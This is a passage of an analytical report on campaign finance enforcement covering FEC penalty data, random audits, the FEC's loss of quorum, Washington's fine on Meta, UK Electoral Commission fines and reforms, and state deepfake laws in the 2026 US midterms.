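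Carroll argues that higher fines alone would not solve the problem, because the donors with the most to gain have little money left to pay them. Political action committees can spread illegal gifts over many candidates to get a particular law passed, but they spend most of what they raise and keep only about 10% after an election, so they are nearly judgment-proof. If a fine bankrupts one, its backers can start another under a new name, and the candidates will still know who gave them the money.

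Carroll cites evidence that groups take riskier decisions than individuals do. Campaigns are groups, so they may care more about the chance of a penalty than about its size, as Becker thought many criminals did. Carroll therefore put more frequent punishment first and higher fines second. The proposals included random audits, letting the FEC impose fines directly, and rewarding people who report breaches.

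Criminal penalties exist too, but prosecutors have used them sparingly. One of only two reported criminal cases Carroll found involved an influence operation. In 1986 Michael Goland wanted Senator Alan Cranston of California to beat his Republican challenger, Ed Zschau. Goland wrote and paid for a television advert supporting an independent candidate, Ed Vallen, to draw votes from Zschau. The advert said Vallen's committee had paid for it. To make that look true, Goland collected cheques from supposed donors and repaid them in cash.

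Goland had run a similar campaign against a senator from Illinois two years earlier. The jury in the California case rejected the felony charges and convicted Goland only of a campaign finance misdemeanour, which carried up to a year in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1992. By then Cranston, who had won the election, was near the end of his six-year term. No one can know whether the advert decided the election.

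### How often does a complaint end in a fine?

The best evidence on penalties comes from *The Devil We Know*, in which Franz coded 747 completed FEC cases, nearly all about the elections of 1996 to 2004. The cases named more than 5,500 people and organisations, typically four per case, because a complaint against a campaign often also names its treasurer and donors.

About 83% of the respondents paid nothing. The FEC dismissed the complaint against 33% and found no reason to believe that another 27% had broken the law. It thought the remaining 23% might have committed a violation but took no further action. Only 16% agreed to a penalty, and fewer than 1% ended up in court.

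The 83% includes innocent people and minor figures in cases where somebody else paid, so it overstates how often enforcement failed. About 30% of cases ended in a fine. The 23% is more worrying, because it means that more possible offenders escaped a fine than paid one.

Those who did pay were paying more than before. Nearly 30% of them owed over $50,000, and 28% owed less than $5,000. In a sample from the early 1990s, fewer than 10% had paid more than $3,000. Franz judges that the FEC worked better than its reputation and was becoming more severe. Tied votes were rare, at 32 of just under 1,500, but when a case included a failed vote, only 9% of those named paid a fine. The data stop in the mid-2000s, and critics still complain that the commission often deadlocks.

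The probability of paying a penalty also depended on who was accused. Franz used a statistical model to predict the outcomes of complaints from advocacy groups, controlling for the subject of the case and several other factors. The predicted chance of a penalty was 26% for a candidate challenging a sitting member of Congress, 15% for a sitting member, and 11% for a national party committee.

Franz sees this as possible favouritism towards the politicians who control the FEC's budget. Another explanation is that established politicians and parties have better lawyers, who prevent some breaches and defend the rest more effectively. In either case, the best-resourced committees are less likely to pay, so a larger fine is needed to deter them.

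### What random audits found

Complaints cover only the breaches that somebody noticed, and counts of takedowns have the same weakness. The FEC briefly avoided this problem by auditing the campaign accounts of randomly chosen members of the House of Representatives after the 1976 elections and publishing the results before the 1978 elections.

About half of the audited members had major violations, including excessive donations and illegal spending, according to a Good Authority article by two political scientists who studied the audits. The rules were new, so many of the breaches may have been mistakes. But the sample was random, so roughly 200 members of the House had probably broken the law, and most of them would never have attracted a complaint.

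Random audits also show how exposure affects elections. *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators’ Election Outcomes and Behavior* (Grose and Wood, 2021) compares audited members with unaudited ones. Because members were selected at random, the unaudited group should have contained just as many violators, whose breaches stayed hidden. Members whose audits revealed violations did about 5 percentage points worse at the next election. That would take a candidate from a comfortable 55% to a tie, a far heavier penalty than any fine the FEC was likely to negotiate.

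The estimate assumes that an audit affected votes only by revealing a violation. If half the audited members had violations and those members lost 5 points, the audited group lost about 2.5 points on average. But if voters also held clean audits against members, some of that loss came from members without violations, and the effect of a violation was smaller than 5 points. Grose and Wood suspect that members with clean audits worried voters would do this. Audited members as a whole made about one more trip home than unaudited members did, and those with violations made about three more.

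Congress removed the Federal Election Commission's power to audit campaigns at random in 1979. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Transparency and the Federal Election Commission* attributes this to the audits being unpopular with some senior members who had violations. Carroll and Franz wanted Congress to restore the power. State-level evidence also supports random audits, though more weakly. In CREW's *How to keep campaigns honest by improving enforcement agencies*, 22% of state legislators who had been through a random audit rated their enforcement agency "very effective", compared with 6% of those who had not.

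### Can voters do the punishing?

A 5-point penalty depends on voters hearing about the breach and caring about it. They may care less now than in the years after Watergate, because partisans are more willing to forgive their own side. *From the FEC to the Ballot Box* (Gaskins, Lochner and colleagues) examined both conditions.

A sample of 730 newspaper articles from 2013 and 2014 covered 106 campaign finance cases. The newspapers sensibly gave more space to criminal cases and to candidates for national office, but for 61% of the cases, no article reported the outcome.

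Researchers asked 2,396 Americans to read one of 23 versions of a news story about an invented Democratic congressman and say how likely they were to vote for him.

| What the story reported | Predicted chance that a reader was unlikely to vote for him |
|---|---|
| No violation | 34% |
| Accused of an excessive donation, then cleared | 44% |
| Accused of sexual misconduct | 51% |
| Accused of accepting $3,700, which was $1,000 over the limit | 59% |
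| Accused of accepting $25,000 | about 65% |
| Accused of illegally coordinating with an outside group | 69% |
| Accused of accepting $200,000 | 70% |
| Accused of spending campaign money on himself | 86% |

Readers cared a good deal about some breaches but ignored a report filed three weeks late, so the formula fines cover a breach that voters won't punish. For excessive donations, the voters' penalty was nearly flat. The illegal excess was almost 200 times larger in the $200,000 version than in the $3,700 version, but the congressman lost only about 11 more points. A candidate who has already exceeded the limit by $1,000 has little electoral reason not to accept more.

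Readers also treated an accusation almost exactly like a conviction, whether it came from a newspaper or the opposing campaign. Anyone who wants to damage a candidate, including an operator planting a false story, can therefore get most of the effect by making the accusation. This damage is a poor basis for deterrence because an accusation hurts honest candidates nearly as much as guilty ones.

Readers in the experiment saw one article about a stranger, with no reply from him and no opponent to compare him with, so the losses in a real campaign are probably smaller. Voters can penalize only candidates and parties, not a firm paid to run fake accounts.

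### Nineteen months without a quorum

Since 1 May 2025, the FEC has had too few members to fine anybody, which makes this period an unplanned test of what happens when the probability of a fine falls close to zero. The commission needs four of its six members for a quorum. It was left with three after President Trump dismissed one commissioner and two Republicans resigned, and a third Republican left that October.

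Without a quorum, FEC staff still reviewed campaign reports, accepted complaints and recommended what to do about them, and published campaign finance data, according to *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), which Broussard wrote as the FEC's chair. They could also continue investigations that the commission had already authorised, according to the FEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). But the FEC could not resolve cases, issue rules or give formal advice. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026), published on 7 October, reported that the FEC had two members going into what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

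The number of stalled cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to the campaign group Public Citizen, which quotes Broussard's figures. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the number was still above 300 in December, and that about a third of those cases were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Once a case passes that limit, the accused will pay no civil penalty, whatever they did. Dozens of cases will probably be dismissed, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

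President Trump nominated two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to fill vacancies on the FEC in February 2026. As of the morning of 7 December, the Senate had not confirmed them, but it was due to vote that evening, and Greenwood expected it to approve them. If confirmed, they would bring the commission to exactly four members, two from each party. Any action needs four votes, so each member could block any case. The FEC would also have fewer experienced staff to work through its backlog, after a year in which it estimates that it lost 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures.

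#### What the gap can tell us

The expected penalty for a breach in the 2026 midterms was low but not zero, because the FEC has until October 2031 to pursue a breach committed in October 2026. A treasurer considering a breach that autumn had to guess whether the commission would regain its quorum, reach the case behind 300 others and find four votes by then. If the treasurer gave the commission only an even chance of regaining its quorum in time, that would halve p, the probability of a penalty, and so double the fine needed to deter a breach.

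The Justice Department could still prosecute knowing and wilful breaches, and newspapers could still report what the FEC published. So the gap is a test of what happens when the FEC's fines stop but other deterrents remain.

The doubled backlog does not show that campaigns broke the law more often. A commission that closes no cases will build up a backlog even if breaches stay constant, and 153 extra cases in a year is about 13 a month. Complaints could also have fallen because people saw no point in filing them, or risen because complaints still attract press coverage. Nobody audited a random sample of campaigns, the only method that has measured the underlying rate of breaches.

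There is no comparison group either, because every federal campaign lost its enforcer on the same day. Spending, the political climate and the use of AI in adverts also changed between 2024 and 2026, so even a clear rise in breaches would have several possible explanations.

Late reports would make a better test, because staff kept recording when each report arrived while the commission could not fine anyone for lateness. A sharp rise in lateness after May 2025, especially among committees that had paid fines before, would be good evidence that the fines had been working. If lateness barely changed, the improvement after 2000 was probably due more to electronic filing, or to habits that persist without fines. Either result would still be weak evidence about covert donations, where the gain is much larger and the FEC rarely detected violations.

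### Washington State's fine on Meta

States enforce their own election laws, and the largest campaign finance penalty in the United States came from Washington State. Washington requires companies that sell political adverts to tell anyone who asks who paid for an advert, how much they paid and whom it reached. The state sued Facebook in 2018 for failing to do this. Facebook paid $238,000 to settle and announced that it would stop accepting adverts about Washington's state and local elections.

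Adverts of that kind kept appearing, and the state sued again in 2020. In October 2022 a judge found that the company, by then called Meta, had intentionally broken the law 822 times. The judge tripled the maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation to $30,000, for a total of about $24.7 million. Meta also had to pay the state's legal costs. The company argued that the law restricts political speech, but an appeals court upheld the penalty in December 2024. Meta then asked the state's Supreme Court to review it.

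This penalty applies per violation, so ten violations instead of 822 would have cost Meta only $300,000. Even the full amount is about 0.012% of Meta's 2025 revenue, or roughly an hour's worth.

Deterrence depends on what Meta gained, so the fine may not be as pointless as that comparison makes it look. Meta's income from Washington's state and local campaigns must have been a tiny part of its revenue, and the $24.7 million may well have been more than it earned from those adverts. After a penalty a hundred times smaller, the company's first response was to stop selling them rather than answer the requests, which suggests that complying would have cost more than the adverts were worth.

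The law was meant to show voters who was paying for adverts, but Meta responded by banning campaign adverts, so candidates for local office lost a cheap way to advertise. Some campaigns got past the ban and advertised without the disclosure the law required. A company that enforces its own ban loosely can still break the law hundreds of times. Stricter enforcement would have taken staff from Meta's other work, and a penalty equal to an hour's revenue probably didn't make it a priority.

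## What would Britain's higher maximum fine change?

Britain's Electoral Commission can fine a party on its own authority, which the FEC can't do for serious breaches. It polices political money and imprints, the notices on campaign material that tell voters who produced it. It doesn't judge whether campaign claims are true, so it could pursue a party for hiding what it spent on AI-generated adverts, but not for running a misleading AI advert with a correct imprint.

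The Commission can impose a fixed fine of £200 for a minor breach and up to £20,000 per offence for anything more serious. The government accepts that larger parties can regard the £20,000 limit as a "cost of doing business". The Commission had been saying the same for years, according to Spotlight on Corruption.

### What campaigners have paid

The Commission's best-known fine followed the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving, had a spending limit of £7 million. The Commission found that Vote Leave had worked jointly with a smaller group, BeLeave, on about £675,000 of online advertising, which put Vote Leave about £449,000 over its limit. In July 2018, the Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000. No single fine could exceed £20,000, so that total required at least four offences. Even if Vote Leave had known in advance that it would be fined,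 the fine would have added only 14% to the cost of the extra spending.

Reform UK's fine in October 2026 was far smaller. Herbert (2026), in *Reform UK handed fine after breaking electoral law*, reports that the party's accounts on X, Instagram and LinkedIn had no imprints between at least November 2025 and January 2026, and neither did a newspaper advert in February. The Commission fined the party £1,750, then raised this to £2,187.50 when it missed the deadline. The party takes in that much in about 36 minutes at its 2025 income. Reform has since paid, and the Commission would not comment on why the payment was late, according to Barber (2026), in *Reform ordered to pay Electoral Commission fine over campaign material rule breaches*.

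The table adds a fine on the Conservative Party from Spotlight's report, one on the far-right party Britain First from PoliticsHome's *Election watchdog slaps far-right Britain First with £44,000 fine for 'multiple breaches'* (2019), and two cases that the Electoral Commission (2025) announced in December and June 2025. An impermissible donation comes from a donor the law bars from giving.

| Who, and when | Breach | Fine | Fine compared with the money involved |
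|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Party, 2017 | Several spending offences | £70,000 | 0.45% of its campaign spending |
| Vote Leave, 2018 | Overspending and related offences | £61,000 | 14% of the £449,000 overspend |
| Britain First, 2019 | Several, including over £200,000 of unregistered donations | £44,200 | at most 22% of those donations |
| True & Fair Party, June 2025 | Kept an impermissible £50,000 past the 30-day deadline | none | 0% |
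| Best for Britain, December 2025 | Returned an impermissible £50,000 after the deadline | £900 | 1.8% of the donation |
| Reform UK, October 2026 | Missing imprints | £2,187.50 | 0.007% of its 2025 income |

Small fines haven't reliably deterred small parties either. Britain First paid more in fines than most in 2019. The Commission later fined it £1,500 for filing its 2022 accounts late, raised that to £1,875 when it didn't pay on time, and fined it again in October 2026 over its 2024 accounts. These repeated breaches may reflect disorganisation more than calculation.

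### The £500,000 plan

The planned limit of £500,000 is 25 times the present one and matches the limit that already applies to referendums in Scotland. The strongest argument for it is that £20,000 can't deter a serious breach even if the Commission catches every offender. Raising the maximum also costs the state almost nothing.

The main worry is the higher maximum's effect on small campaigners, many of whom rely on volunteer treasurers. The UK government promises safeguards for smaller parties but doesn't describe them. If the safeguard were a lower maximum for parties with lower incomes, the new limit would become a rough kind of scaled penalty.

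The £500,000 maximum would be set in secondary legislation rather than in the Representation of the People Bill, which makes it quicker to update but leaves the timing to ministers. Spotlight on Corruption's *New Representation of the People Bill* (2026) calls for Parliament to write the figure into the Bill. This kind of discretion has led to a long delay before. As of March 2026, no government had brought into force a rule Parliament passed in 2009 requiring larger donors to declare whether someone else had given them money for the donation.

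Ministers published the Bill on 12 February 2026. MPs considered it at report stage on 2 September (Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026)), and the Lords debated it on 14 September and sent it to committee (The Cambridge Town Owl's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026)). According to Picton and Hawley, the government had tabled almost 300 amendments by late November, and peers expected to reach the political finance parts over the next few weeks. The current £20,000 maximum applies until the Bill finishes in the Lords, both Houses agree on the amendments, and ministers then take up the new limit.

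The Bill would also let the Commission penalise candidates and local campaign groups. Only the police and courts can now pursue many breaches by these campaigners, and they usually consider prosecution disproportionate. For these campaigners, the Commission's new power to fine them would probably matter more than the higher maximum.

### A maximum of 4% of spending

The Committee on Standards in Public Life proposed a maximum fine of 4% of campaign spending or £500,000, whichever is higher. This would go further than the government's plan only for the largest campaigns.

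| Maximum fine per offence | Party spending £30 million | Campaigner spending £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Present limit | £20,000 (0.07%) | £20,000 (2%) |
| Planned limit | £500,000 (1.7%) | £500,000 (50%) |
| 4% of spending, with no fixed sum | £1.2 million | £40,000 |
| The Committee's proposal | £1.2 million (4%) | £500,000 (50%) |

Labour spent about £30 million on the 2024 general election and the Conservatives about £24 million. All other parties together spent about £15 million, so the 4% would probably have raised the maximum for only those two. A pure percentage would give the smaller campaigner a much lower maximum, only twice today's.

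An advantage of a percentage-based maximum is that it rises with campaign spending. In 2023 the government raised spending limits by 80%, but the maximum fine stayed at £20,000. Britain's data protection regulator can already fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine up to 10%.

The best objection to the higher maximum is that declared spending is a poor basis for it. A party that leaves £2 million out of its return also lowers its maximum fine by £80,000, unless the Commission adds the money back. Some breaches have no obvious link to a campaign. Reform's accounts, for example, lacked imprints in late 2025, when no general election was near, so it isn't clear which spending the 4% would have applied to. As AI makes campaigning cheaper, spending also understates what a campaign can gain.

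### Stronger powers to investigate

The Commission can demand documents from banks, suppliers and social media companies only after it opens a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. It may need the documents to establish those grounds. *The Rycroft Review* (Rycroft, 2026), a government-commissioned inquiry into foreign money in British politics, concluded that gaps in the Commission's powers had "seriously hobbled" it. The Commission can't act on suspicious activity as it happens, whereas the regulators of charities and financial firms can ask questions without a formal investigation.

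The UK Government agreed in *The Rycroft Review HM Government Response* to let the Electoral Commission require information from any person or organisation, and to let other public bodies share information with it. The promised power may turn out narrower. Jeffrey (2026), in *Why won't Labour give the Electoral Commission some teeth?*, written for the campaign group Unlock Democracy, backs a Lords amendment that would extend the power beyond information on income and expenditure. That limit would matter for AI campaigns because much of the evidence would be account records and chatbot logs.

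One argument against wider powers is that a regulator able to demand papers from anyone, without suspecting an offence, could burden volunteers and small donors or spend its time on speculative searches. The powers would also do little against an operator with no suppliers, accounts or staff in Britain, because the Commission can't compel anyone abroad to answer.

The Commission must also prove its cases to the criminal standard, even though the fines are civil. Spotlight wants the civil standard, which would let the Commission fine a party when it is only 70% sure. But 30% of the parties fined on evidence of that strength would be innocent, and each could be fined up to £500,000. The Commission does make mistakes. In 2019 a court overturned the maximum £20,000 fine it had imposed on Darren Grimes, who ran BeLeave. Raising the maximum fine therefore makes a lower standard of proof harder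 to justify.

### Longer prison sentences

Most offences under the main political finance law carry at most a year in prison. Nobody has ever served time for one, and the highest fine from a criminal court is £6,000. Spotlight wants a maximum of 10 years for serious offences, in line with a Law Commission proposal on electoral fraud.

A longer maximum sentence could make offenders easier to catch, as well as punish them more. Rycroft points out that police may use intrusive surveillance only when a suspect could reasonably expect at least three years in prison, which a one-year maximum rules out. The head of the National Crime Agency told Parliament that an investigation would take considerably longer than the sentence it could lead to. Prison also punishes the person who broke the law, whereas a party can pay a fine out of its next donation.

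The government accepts the aim but has put the change off to a later law, saying it needs time to consult and to avoid catching campaigners who make honest mistakes. Part of that concern is about a related proposal by Rycroft, which would make guilt easier to prove just as the penalty rose. It would allow courts to convict people who had reasonable cause to suspect an offence, even if prosecutors can't show that they knew.

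A higher maximum may also change less than it seems to. A 10-year maximum sentence would allow intrusive surveillance only where a court might realistically impose three years. Rycroft was satisfied that bribery and national security laws already cover cases like that of Nathan Gill, a politician convicted of taking bribes to speak in support of Russia.

### More money for the regulator

The Commission's budget is about £1 per registered voter, compared with £5.88 in Canada and £24.46 in Australia. The comparison is rough because some foreign commissions also run elections. A better argument for more funding is that the Commission's workload is about to grow. The government estimates that its new enforcement powers will cost about £1.3 million a year. In 2024, 4,515 candidates stood.

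The counterargument is that the Commission has enforced less as its funding has grown. Its overall budget rose from £17 million in 2021 to over £46 million in 2026. Its spending on regulation rose from £8.3 million in 2019/20 to £13.2 million in 2024/25, while the number of investigations it completed fell from 132 to 14. Some of the money went on helping parties comply, which may prevent breaches, but more funding alone evidently doesn't lead to more cases.

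### Is the fine too small, or the chance of paying it?

For most breaches, the legal maximum isn't what keeps fines low. The Commission imposed seven fines in 2024/25, worth £7,450 in total, or about £1,060 each. The average has not exceeded about £5,300, roughly a quarter of the limit, in any year since 2017/18. Reform's original £1,750 fine was less than 9% of the limit. A higher limit would raise such fines only if the Commission set them in proportion to it. The same share of £500,000 would be £43,750, or 0.14% of Reform's 2025 income.

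The limit seems to matter in a few serious cases, where a campaign has most to gain. Suppose a campaign values £449,000 of illegal spending at exactly what it cost. At £20,000 per offence, even certain detection would not deter it unless the Commission could prove more than 22 offences. One £500,000 fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above 90%. The Vote Leave case involved at least four offences, and four such fines would deter the campaign if the chance of paying were above about 22%. So the higher maximum could matter a good deal, but only if the Commission catches a fair share of large breaches and can prove several offences in each.

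There is little sign that the authorities catch that many. London's Metropolitan Police told Spotlight that it had opened no investigation into the two main donation offences since 2010. It has received 50 to 60 allegations about political funding since 2023, most of them from the Commission. The head of the National Crime Agency has suggested that the Met has two cases open, so its record may be slightly better. Across the country, Spotlight found 28 police cases over donations since 2006, 12 of which led to charges and six to convictions.

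Fewer investigations don't prove that more offenders escape. Britain has held fewer national votes since 2019, and the Commission decided that year to advise parties first and make enforcement the exception. In 2022 ministers also asked it to consider requesting improvements before imposing fines. The Bill would end ministers' power to issue such guidance, though a Conservative peer has given notice to oppose that clause, according to Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*. Parties may also be complying better, but nobody can tell without random audits like those the FEC ran in the 1970s.

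Campaigners' beliefs matter as much as the true figure, and the public has lost confidence in enforcement. The share of people in the Commission's survey who thought the authorities would act if a party broke the rules fell from 60% in 2018 to 30% in 2023. Party officials know the system better than the public does, but at least one also had a low opinion of it. Jeffrey reports that an undercover Channel 4 film showed Reform's head of policy calling the Commission "dumb and ineffective" to a potential American donor.

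On this evidence, the low chance of paying a fine limits deterrence more than the maximum fine does for most offences. Raising a large party's maximum from £500,000 to £1.2 million would multiply its expected penalty by 2.4, and so would raising its chance of paying from 10% to 24%. A higher chance of paying would also increase the expected penalty for every smaller campaigner, whom the 4% rule wouldn't affect. But that chance is harder to raise than the maximum, and AI may lower it. The Commission has warned that donors could use AI to split a large gift into many small ones. A foreign donor's £100,000 could arrive as 200 gifts of £500, none of them large enough for the party to have to check who sent it.

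## Did state deepfake laws restrain campaigns in the 2026 US midterms?

By June 2026, 31 US states had passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos of real people. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) gives this count, which comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most of these states acted in 2024 or later, so the elections of 3 November 2026 were the first big test for many of the laws.

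### What the laws require

Of the 31 states, 28 require a disclosure. In many of them, a campaign can show its opponent confessing to a bribe that never happened, as long as the advert carries a warning that the footage is artificial. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some deepfakes even if they carry a warning. The table compares those three bans with Oregon's disclosure rule. The Minnesota entry comes from the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024) and describes the law as of July 2024. The Oregon entry comes from the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024).

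| State | Rule | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Ban | All year | $5,000 and five years in prison |
| Minnesota | Ban | 90 days before an election | $1,000 and 90 days for a first offence, $10,000 and five years for a repeat |
| Texas | Ban | 30 days before an election | $4,000 and a year in jail |
| Oregon | Disclosure | All year | $10,000 civil penalty |

Even the bans are narrower than they look. Maryland's law requires actual or intended harm to a voter but doesn't define that harm, so misleading people about a candidate may not be enough for a conviction.

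Most of the laws let candidates sue. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, candidates in Montana and Virginia can sue over the use of their likeness, much as a company sues over a trademark. In Maryland and Oregon, only the state can enforce the law.

Many of the laws apply only near an election. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 28 states with such laws, 18 of which covered only material distributed within a set number of days of an election. The period is usually 90 days, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. For the 2026 midterms, that period began on 5 August.

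Some state deepfake laws also don't cover federal races. A Louisiana law of June 2026 requires warnings on adverts that falsely depict state and local candidates. Anyone who breaks it and deceives voters or damages a candidate's reputation faces a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison, or both. But the law excludes federal candidates, so a fabricated video of someone running for Congress needs no warning. Federal law doesn't require one either, and the FEC could not have fined anyone because it had no quorum.

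### How much campaigns spent on AI adverts

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, has tried to count the adverts that used AI. Its first tally, published in late May, found 33, of which 20 had first run since the beginning of April (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The table adds the project's September update, the October figures from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), and the post-election total from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Deck's total presumably continues the same count.

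| Date of count | Adverts found | Spending on them | Share with an AI label | Share from Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7m | 48% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80m | 31% | 80% |
| 11 October | 220 | over $137m | 27% | 81% |
| After the election | – | $187m | – | 90% |

The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle. Still, the $187 million spent on AI adverts in 2026 was under 3% of total spending on political adverts, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Nearly all of that money bought airtime, which costs the same whether or not AI made the advert.

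The researchers looked for adverts with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports about AI adverts, and had coders flag suspicious visuals for the team to confirm. They warn that this undercounts AI adverts, because AI can be hard to spot and often nobody has to disclose it. Labelled adverts are also much easier to find this way than good unlabelled fakes, so the true share of AI adverts without a label is probably higher than the 69% they found in September or the 73% in October.

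The share of labelled adverts fell even though the 90-day laws had come into force in August, but the project's method alone could explain much of the fall. Only eight or nine of the 56 adverts added between the September and October counts can have carried a label. The project had barely started its visual coding in May, and coders who look for AI without relying on labels will find more unlabelled adverts. Some of the adverts added in October may also have first run months earlier.

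### Why the count doesn't show that the laws failed

An unlabelled AI advert is often legal. Nineteen states have no deepfake law, and the laws in the others usually cover only realistic depictions of things a real person never did. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, points out that campaigns also use AI to replace stock footage, such as a clip of a handshake. Such a clip would normally need no label in any state. Nobody has worked out how many of the 220 adverts broke a law.

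An AI label on a campaign video doesn't show that a law worked, either, because Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political adverts, and some campaigns label for other reasons. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an AI video from January in which Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, showed John Cornyn, his rival for the Republican Senate nomination, dancing with a Democrat. The video ended with an AI disclaimer, although a bill to require disclaimers in Texas had stalled in the state Senate the year before. A few days later, Cornyn's campaign posted an AI video of another rival without a disclaimer.

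The count also has no comparison group. AI video improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and spending would probably have risen sharply with or without state laws, though it might have risen more without them.

### A better test

Researchers could estimate the laws' effect by comparing states that have a disclosure law with states that don't, counting only realistic fakes of candidates, since those are what the laws regulate. In an invented example, 60% of these adverts carry a label in states with a law during the last 90 days of the campaign, and 40% do in the other states. That 20-point gap could reflect other differences between the states, so researchers would also need figures from before the 90 days. If the shares then were 45% and 40%, the gap grew from 5 points to 20, and the best estimate of the law's effect would be 15 points.

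The existing count of 220 adverts in 34 states averages between six and seven per state, which is too few to compare states with and without labelling laws. The comparison would also be biased because the researchers found some adverts through their labels. A fair test needs a random sample of all political adverts, which coders check for AI in the same way in every state. Even then, the comparison could miss the laws' effect, because a national group that makes one advert for ten states may label it everywhere when only three of them require it.

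Louisiana's exemption allows a cleaner comparison, because federal and state candidates there face the same voters but the law covers only the state candidates. However, Louisiana elects its governor and legislature in odd-numbered years, so the comparison will probably have to wait until 2027.

In the month since the midterms, nobody seems to have published a study of whether state deepfake laws restrained campaigns. Earlier evidence is scarce because campaigns and officials hardly used the laws in the 2024 elections, according to Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes*.

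### What a campaign gains by leaving the label off

Without such a study, we can still ask whether the fines gave campaigns a reason to comply. Adding a label costs almost nothing, so a campaign leaves it off only if it expects the advert to work better without it.

A disclosure label probably makes a deepfake less persuasive. The Kansas Press Association article describes a 2025 study in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images with or without warning labels. People who saw the labels were less likely to believe the posts, though labels that only identified an image as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it. A campaign that labels a deepfake also admits to something voters dislike. In a survey Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make an opponent say something they never said.

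In the September count, spending averaged about $550,000 on each unlabelled advert and about $350,000 on each labelled one. Suppose a label would make a $550,000 advert 10% less effective, so that leaving it off is worth $55,000. If the campaign has a one-in-ten chance of paying a fine, as in the illustrative chain, the fine would have to exceed $550,000 to make labelling worthwhile. Oregon's maximum is $10,000, which gives an expected penalty of $1,000, or about 0.2% of what the advert cost to run. A campaign that cared only about the fine would therefore add the label only if it reduced the advert's effectiveness by less than about 0.2%.

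### Jonathan Lockwood's videos

Oregon's law took effect in March 2024, but its first test came in 2026. Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide, was seeking the Republican nomination for the congressional seat held by Janelle Bynum, a Democrat. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes the unlabelled AI videos that Lockwood posted on social media. One video, which had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by early July, showed Bynum with claws and the state's governor with glowing eyes, menacing terrified children in what looked like a Satanic ritual. In another, Bynum wore a McDonald's uniform and handed a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room.

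Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different district, complained to the state on 15 May. Lockwood lost the primary that month to a county commissioner who took 60% of the vote. The Secretary of State's office told Axios in August that its investigation was ongoing (*AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*, 2026), and no outcome appears to be public yet.

The $10,000 maximum is modest even for a losing campaign with a small budget. Campaigns paid $50 per thousand views for online video in 2024, so buying 300,000 views would have cost $15,000. Many of Lockwood's viewers presumably lived outside the district, so their views were worth less than those an advertiser would buy. A court might also treat each video as a separate violation, which would raise the maximum. Legal fees could be a bigger cost, because Oregon's law makes the losing side pay the winner's. This increases what a guilty campaign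 could lose, but it also gives the state a reason to bring only cases it is sure of winning.

It is far from certain that the law covers these videos. It applies only to depictions that a reasonable person would believe are real, and it exempts satire and parody. Lockwood told state officials that nobody could mistake the videos for real events, and Facebook commenters had immediately spotted the AI. If that argument succeeds, the most outrageous fakes will carry the least legal risk.

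A subtler fake in another Oregon race fits the law better. In October a political action committee opposing Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for Multnomah County chair, posted a picture that made her look grim and, according to the complaint, 15 to 20 years older. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) found metadata indicating that a Google AI tool had made the picture. A donor who helped the committee said the designer had used Photoshop, not AI. That may be no defence, since the law covers "artificial intelligence techniques or similar digital technology". The committee removed the picture from its website soon after OPB told the donor about the complaint, but left it on Instagram.

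Colorado has at least reached a decision in one case, a complaint against the Independence Institute, a conservative think tank. The institute posted an AI-generated video that showed state senator Cathy Kipp working as a grocery cashier and keeping a customer's change for education. Colorado requires an AI disclaimer to be as large as the other captions, but the video's was much smaller and stayed up for about three seconds. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reports that the hearing officer agreed the disclaimer was deficient but dismissed the complaint because the video was satire. Kipp complained in August, and the news of the dismissal came three weeks after voters approved the education measure she had sponsored. Two other deepfake complaints are still pending in Colorado.

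### The Texas Senate race

Well-funded campaigns have even less to fear from the fines. Paxton beat Cornyn and faced James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator, in November. Rogelberg describes a Paxton advert in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico replied that the campaign was lying about a candidate, and that he had tried to pass a law banning deepfakes.

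Advertisers spent over $112 million on the race from 8 to 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The maximum fine under the Texas ban, $4,000, equals about one minute of that spending. Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing on adverts in that period apart from about $800,000 it coordinated with the Republican Party, and the maximum fine is 0.5% of that amount. Outside groups paid for 82.5% of the advertising, and a fine on the candidate wouldn't affect them.

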